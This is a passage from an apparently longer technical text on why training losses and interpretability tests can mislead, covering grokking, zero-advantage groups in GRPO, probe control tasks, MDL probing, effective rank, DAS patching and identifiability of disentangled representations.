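In grokking, the training loss is flat because it is already close to zero. A network fits its training examples almost perfectly, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes accurate on those too. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside one such network, a small transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113 from 30% of all possible pairs.

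The finished network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotating. For inputs *a* and *b*, it scores each possible answer *c* with a sum of waves of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every wave equals 1, so with equal weights the score is 5. For an answer that is off by one, the waves mostly cancel and the score is about −2.

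Nanda and colleagues used this to define two measures they could compute at any point in training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the waves at the five frequencies remain in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those waves are removed. A network that has memorised its examples shouldn't need the waves, so removing them should raise its loss only a little.

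| Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat and high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the network was replacing memorised answers with a general method, but neither the training loss nor the test loss, the usual check on held-out data, reflected this progress.

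The network kept changing because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and isn't part of the plotted loss. Memorising takes larger weights than the general method does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, these networks did not grok.

### Grokking research since 2023

Nanda and colleagues' measures explain grokking better than they predict it. The measures depend on the five frequencies, which the researchers found by studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the jump would happen.

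Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026, *Two Speeds of Learning*) looked for measures that don't require knowing the network's method. They split each network into an encoder and a readout (the last layer), and measured how easily the encoder's codes for different answers could be told apart. On three standard grokking tasks, 5% to 50% of the total improvement in this measure on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. During that time, the readout was adapting mainly to the training examples and wasn't yet using the slowly improving features in a way that worked on new inputs.

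A late rise in test accuracy doesn't always mean that features were improving beforehand. Chou and colleagues re-examined a reported case of grokking on MNIST, in which the original researchers had multiplied the initial weights by more than four and trained on only 1,000 images. The encoder's features got worse during the plateau. With normal initial weights and the full training set, the delay in test accuracy disappeared.

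Existing measures can also fail to detect hidden progress. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to decide whether two numbers are both odd or both even. The restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss, and the measures from the parity research gave no useful early sign of the drop in test loss.

Lin and Wang got an earlier signal by disturbing training. They raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network became accurate on new examples. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect. Later, more weight decay reliably hastened the rise in test accuracy, and less delayed it. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, but it can't serve as a practical warning because the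 effect of each disturbance is known only after the disturbed network has finished learning. Analyzing one training run required 3,310 disturbed copies. Lin and Wang also studied only runs with a clear, long plateau, and 105 of 1,000 runs on this task met their criteria.

A flat training loss is therefore weak evidence of what comes next. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) notes that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok or may never do so. Even learning the right feature may not be enough for good test accuracy. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the useful feature gets close to its correct strength, but leftover fitting of irrelevant details still delays good test accuracy or prevents it.

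### When a loss of zero means no learning

In the examples so far, a low loss at least meant that the network did well on its training data. In some kinds of reinforcement learning it doesn't even mean that. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a reward *r*, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer *i* is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

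*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

The part of the loss that depends on the rewards, the policy term, is

−(1/*G*) Σ min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ)*A*ᵢ)

where *G* is the number of answers and *ρ*ᵢ is the current probability of answer *i* divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio close to 1. Minimising the term makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

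If all four answers to a question are right, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the policy term and its gradient are then exactly zero for any model weights, so the model learns nothing from these answers.

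The table describes the first update after the model writes its answers, when every *ρ*ᵢ is 1. The last column gives a factor in the size of the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that this factor equals the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G* when *k* of the *G* answers are right.

| Rewards | Advantages | Policy term | Update factor |
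|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy term is zero in every row because the advantages within a group always add up to zero. Its value is the same whether the model gets everything right, gets everything wrong, or is learning as fast as it can. Only the gradient differs between mixed and unanimous groups.

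*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes two runs that show how hard a flat loss can be to interpret. In one, the task was so hard that every answer was wrong for 156 steps, and the model had nothing to learn from. In the other, a model with 32 billion weights was training on competition mathematics, and 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. The total loss can also mislead by changing when the policy term contributes nothing, because many versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

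Verma recommends recording the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal, with separate counts for all right and all wrong. The questions are probably too easy if all the answers are right and too hard if all are wrong. Partial credit makes equal rewards less common, but it also gives the model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews other remedies. DAPO replaces equal-reward groups with new samples, GRESO tries to predict which questions will produce such groups and skips those questions, and RL-ZVP calculates nonzero advantages from how uncertain the model was about each token.

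## Testing what a model has learned, and tests that mislead

If a model's loss can stay flat while it learns and be zero when it has learned nothing, researchers have to examine the representation directly. But many tests of the representation also involve training, and the loss from that training can be low for the wrong reason.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A successful probe shows only that a probe of that kind can predict the labels from the representation, and a powerful probe may itself perform most of the computation needed to predict them.

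In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a task a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using representations from ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in its context. They then made a control task by giving each distinct word one of the same labels at random, so "dog" might be a verb wherever it appears. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

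| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the same network did almost as well on meaningless labels. The probes were scored on new sentences, but most of the words had appeared in training, so memorised labels still worked. On a second task, finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, the large network did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Control tasks are baselines, like the sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts.

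Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. With the large network as the probe, ELMo's second layer and a version of ELMo with untrained layers had almost the same accuracy, 97.0% and 97.1%, but their selectivity was 8.8 and 1.6. Someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained version rely on recognising individual words, which is harder to do from the second layer.

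Selectivity is meant to measure what the probe can do by itself, but accuracy on random labels also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by repeating a control task on a language model with random weights, where accuracy dropped substantially for all three kinds of probe it tested. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. In English, "run" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task every word has a single label, which makes the task relatively trivial. Control tasks are still a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends them, but takes low selectivity to mean only that nobody can tell what the probe relied on.

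### How much data a probe needs

A probe that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary labels needs more examples than one that can follow a simple pattern. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this difference into a score. In their setup, a sender has the representations and the labels, and a receiver has only the representations. The sender transmits a small batch of labels uncompressed. Both train the same probe on that batch, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. Both then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the receiver has all the labels.

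If the probe assigns probability *p* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 5 bits for 1/32. The total number of bits is therefore low if the probe predicts well after only a few examples.

A probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.5% accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, but the real labels took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The real labels still took fewer kilobits to send, at 173 compared with 302 for the random ones.

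However, the message length can rank representations differently depending on how many labels the researcher has. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found that 461 labelled words gave the shortest message for ELMo's lowest layer, while 474,838 gave the shortest for the layer above it. They propose choosing a target loss *ε* and measuring how many examples the probe needs to reach it:

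*n*(*ε*) = min{*n* : *L*(*n*) ≤ *ε*}

Here *L*(*n*) is the average loss on new data after training on *n* examples. The table shows their results for recognising handwritten digits in MNIST from three representations.

| Representation | Loss with 60 labelled images | Loss with 31,936 labelled images | Images needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
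| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Code of a VAE trained on MNIST | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

The VAE's code looks best with 60 images, although none of the three representations is good enough to be useful at that point, and it is the worst of the three with all the images. The new measure avoids a premature ranking because it gives "more than 60" for all three when only 60 images are available.

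The same work gives an artificial example of an extreme reversal. Each input is a string of 50 bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of ones appear in 20 particular positions. One representation is a single bit that matches the label 90% of the time, and the other is the raw string. With the single bit, the probe reaches 90% accuracy immediately and never improves. With the raw string, the probe does poorly until it has about 50 independent examples, when it can solve a set of equations to find the 20 positions and predict every label correctly.

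The raw string scores better than the noisy bit only if the probe can solve those equations. A linear probe could hardly use the string, so the noisy bit would score better however much data the probe had. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the choice of probe. It also depends on the target loss, which some probe must be able to reach.

### Counting the dimensions that a code uses

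Probes need labels, which are often scarce in self-supervised learning. Another approach is to check for partial collapse directly by measuring how many dimensions the codes use.

In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found partial collapse in SimCLR, although one might expect a contrastive loss to spread the codes in every direction. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet, collected its 128-dimensional codes for new images, and calculated the variance of the codes along 128 perpendicular directions. The variance was practically zero in several of them.

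They derived two possible causes from simplified linear networks. One is that the augmentations alter a feature more than it differs between images. For example, if random colour changes are larger than the natural differences in colour between photos, colour doesn't help match two versions of a photo, and the network's weights for it shrink. The other cause arises only in networks with more than one layer. In a two-layer network, the first layer's strength along a direction, *σ*₁, grows at a rate proportional to *σ*₁*σ*₂², where *σ*₂ is the second layer's strength along the same direction. If both strengths are 0.1, the first layer grows a thousandth as fast as it would if both were 1, so directions that start out weak stay far behind.

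Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What Shapes the Loss Landscape of Self Supervised Learning?*, dispute the explanation based on augmentations. In their analysis, strong augmentations are not enough to cause collapse in the linear setting that Jing and colleagues studied, because the loss also pushes different images apart, which cancels the pull to ignore augmented features. With SimCLR's exact loss, a direction can collapse only if the variance from augmentation is at least *N* times the variance between images, where *N* is the number of images. They show that fixing the average length of the codes makes collapse easier.

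Collapse isn't always harmful. Ziyin and colleagues cite experiments by Cosentino and colleagues in which some collapse under strong augmentation improved the representation. In SimCLR, the 128-dimensional code comes from a projector, a small network that takes the representation as input and that the designer discards after training. Jing and colleagues found that the representation itself collapsed only when they trained without a projector.

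Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed a single number for how many dimensions a set of codes uses, the effective rank. It starts from the singular values *σ*ₖ of the table of codes, which measure how far the codes extend along perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares *p*ₖ, and the effective rank is

exp(−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

This is 4 when the four singular values are equal, and 2 when two are equal and the other two are zero. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is only about 1.2, even though all four singular values are nonzero.

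The effective rank can indicate quality without labels because a linear probe can only recombine the dimensions a code already uses. If the codes vary in just five directions, the probe can't produce the many independent outputs it would need to separate a thousand classes. Garrido and colleagues tested the measure on 110 models trained with five methods. When they chose each method's settings by the highest effective rank, accuracy was on average within half a point of what they got when they used ImageNet's labels to choose.

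They had deliberately varied some settings that affect the rank, so their runs differed in what the measure detects. They also warn against comparing different methods by rank, and say that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. A few degenerate models had full rank but performed poorly.

Independent noise has full rank, so if the noise-copying encoder in the moving-dot videos produced a code of 512 independent noise values, the code's effective rank would be about 511 when measured on 25,600 samples, the number Garrido and colleagues used. A code containing only the dot's two coordinates has an effective rank of at most 2, so choosing the code with the higher rank would mean choosing the noise.

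As part of the theory behind the measure, Garrido and colleagues cite Cover's theorem, which states that a linear classifier is more likely to be able to fit a random labelling of points when the points have more dimensions. A high rank therefore makes any labelling easier to fit, even a meaningless one, whether or not the code contains anything about the images.

### Swapping a learned direction between inputs

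Interventions test whether a network uses some part of its representation. Bhagat and colleagues intervened on the training data by removing the mixing matrix from their toy network's labels. With a trained network, researchers often use activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another. For example, a language model reads a positive film review and is about to complete "This movie is" with "great". The researchers copy in part of its state from a negative review and measure how far the output shifts towards "terrible".

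Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part to copy. If *h* is the state for the positive review, *h*′ is the state for the negative one, and *d* is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

*h* + *d* *d*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*)

The patched activation has the negative review's value along *d* and the positive review's values in all perpendicular directions. Training adjusts *d* to make the model give the negative review's answer. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of that answer approaches 1. A large shift in the output then looks like evidence that the model represents sentiment along *d*.

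In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared DAS with copying the whole state from another input, which requires no training. At the readout, the last state before the output, this copy gives exactly the model's output for that other input. The resulting change in the log odds between the two answers is the total effect, *T*. They trained DAS at the readout of 14 models, with up to 32 billion weights, on 90 tasks. Some direction had an effect clearly above *T* in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded *T* in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was between 1.64*T* and 3.00*T*, depending on the model. When they started from the same directions but trained with a squared error that had *T* as the target, the effect differed from *T* by a median of only 3.0%.

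Copying part of a state can have more effect than copying all of it because the rest may partly undo the change. Suppose the state has two numbers, the output is their sum, and the only difference between two inputs is that the first number is larger by 1 for the second input. Copying the whole state from the second input to the first raises the output by 1. Now let *d* be (0.92, 0.38), which is halfway between the direction in which the two states differ, (1, 0), and the direction that raises the output fastest, (0.71, 0.71). Copying only along *d* raises the first number by 0.85. It also raises the second by 0.35, even though that number is the same for both inputs, so the output rises by about 1.2.

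In a more serious case, the output depends only on the second number. Copying the whole state then has no effect, because the network doesn't use the difference between the inputs. But copying only the component along (0.71, 0.71) raises both numbers, and therefore the output, by 0.5. A researcher who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that the network uses the difference.

On tasks with two possible answers, the direction in which the real models' state changed was typically about 80 degrees from the direction that the output read. For that angle, Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula for the largest possible effect, (*T*/2)(1 + 1/cos *θ*), gives about 3.3*T*. Testing on new data did not expose the problem. On the test prompts of RAVEL, a benchmark whose tasks include matching cities to languages, DAS exceeded *T* in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it.

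Inside the network, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested in six small models. At 4,300 places, DAS shifted the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these shifts were small, with a median of 0.04*T*. In published comparisons on the CausalGym benchmark, which ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS has typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. At least part of that lead comes from the loss used to train DAS.

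The squared-error version removes most of the excess, but it can still find the wrong direction, because its loss is zero for any direction whose effect is exactly *T*. In the example where the output is the sum of the two numbers, both (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have an effect of exactly 1, although the inputs differ only along (1, 0). Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that their comparison measures the size of an effect and can't show whether a direction represents the intended concept. Makelov and colleagues describe some excess effects as illusions, whereas Wu and colleagues argue that they can reveal real structure that is normally inactive in the network.

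### Proving that every minimum has the property

Tests of a trained model can't show what another training run would produce. An identifiability result is a proof that all solutions with the lowest possible loss on an objective share the intended property, usually apart from harmless differences such as the order of the components. If the proof applies and training reaches the minimum, the designer doesn't need to rely on the inductive bias of training to lead to a good solution.

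Some objectives can't have such a guarantee. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to put each factor of variation in a set of images, such as an object's shape, size or position, into a separate component of the code. They proved that this is impossible from unlabelled images without assumptions about both the model and the data.

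For example, suppose that every image shows a dot, and that its horizontal position *z*₁ and vertical position *z*₂ are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance. Define two new variables:

*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2

*u* and *v* are also independent Gaussians with the same variance, but moving the dot sideways changes both of them. A decoder can convert *u* and *v* back into the positions and draw exactly the same images, so the images contain no evidence about which pair of variables produced them.

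The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, not just Gaussian ones. If the positions are uniformly distributed, one can transform each into a Gaussian variable, mix them as above, and transform the results back into uniform variables.

Real images may have structure that makes some solutions easier to find, so Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods in practice, training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. The method and the strength of its extra loss term together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Neither the training loss nor its separate terms reliably showed which models had separated the factors well.

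Choosing the settings on a different, labelled dataset hardly helped either. Models with those settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones on the same measure of separation 59.3% of the time. Measuring separation requires the true factors, so a designer without labels could have trained a good model without being able to recognise it.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that designers need explicit supervision, implicit supervision or suitable inductive biases. Explicit supervision means labels for the factors. Implicit supervision can be the knowledge that two images share a factor, for example because they show the same object from two angles.

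Restricting how the factors combine can restore a guarantee. In linear independent component analysis, each measurement is a weighted sum of independent factors, and a classic result shows that non-Gaussian factors are identifiable up to order and scale. With two uniform factors, the possible values fill a square, and mixing them as in the dot example turns the square into a diamond. When *u* is at its maximum, *v* must be zero, so *u* and *v* are no longer independent, and a method that looks for independent components can reject them. A model that can also stretch and squeeze the variables, as in the theorem, can remove this dependence.

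Changes over time can also provide the missing evidence. Suppose the dot's horizontal position stays fixed throughout a video, while its vertical position is random in each frame. Within a single frame, *u* and *v* are still independent. But *u* in one frame and *v* in the next both contain the fixed horizontal position, so they have a correlation of 0.5 across videos. The true positions have no such correlation, so an objective that compares frames can distinguish the two codes. Locatello and colleagues consider this kind of data especially promising because Hyvärinen and Morioka had already proved identifiability for some nonlinear time-series models.

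These proofs hold only if the data meet the assumptions, which researchers usually can't verify for real photos or text. They also apply to exact minima, and Nielsen and colleagues' pairs of models show that such a guarantee may not hold for models that are only close to the minimum.
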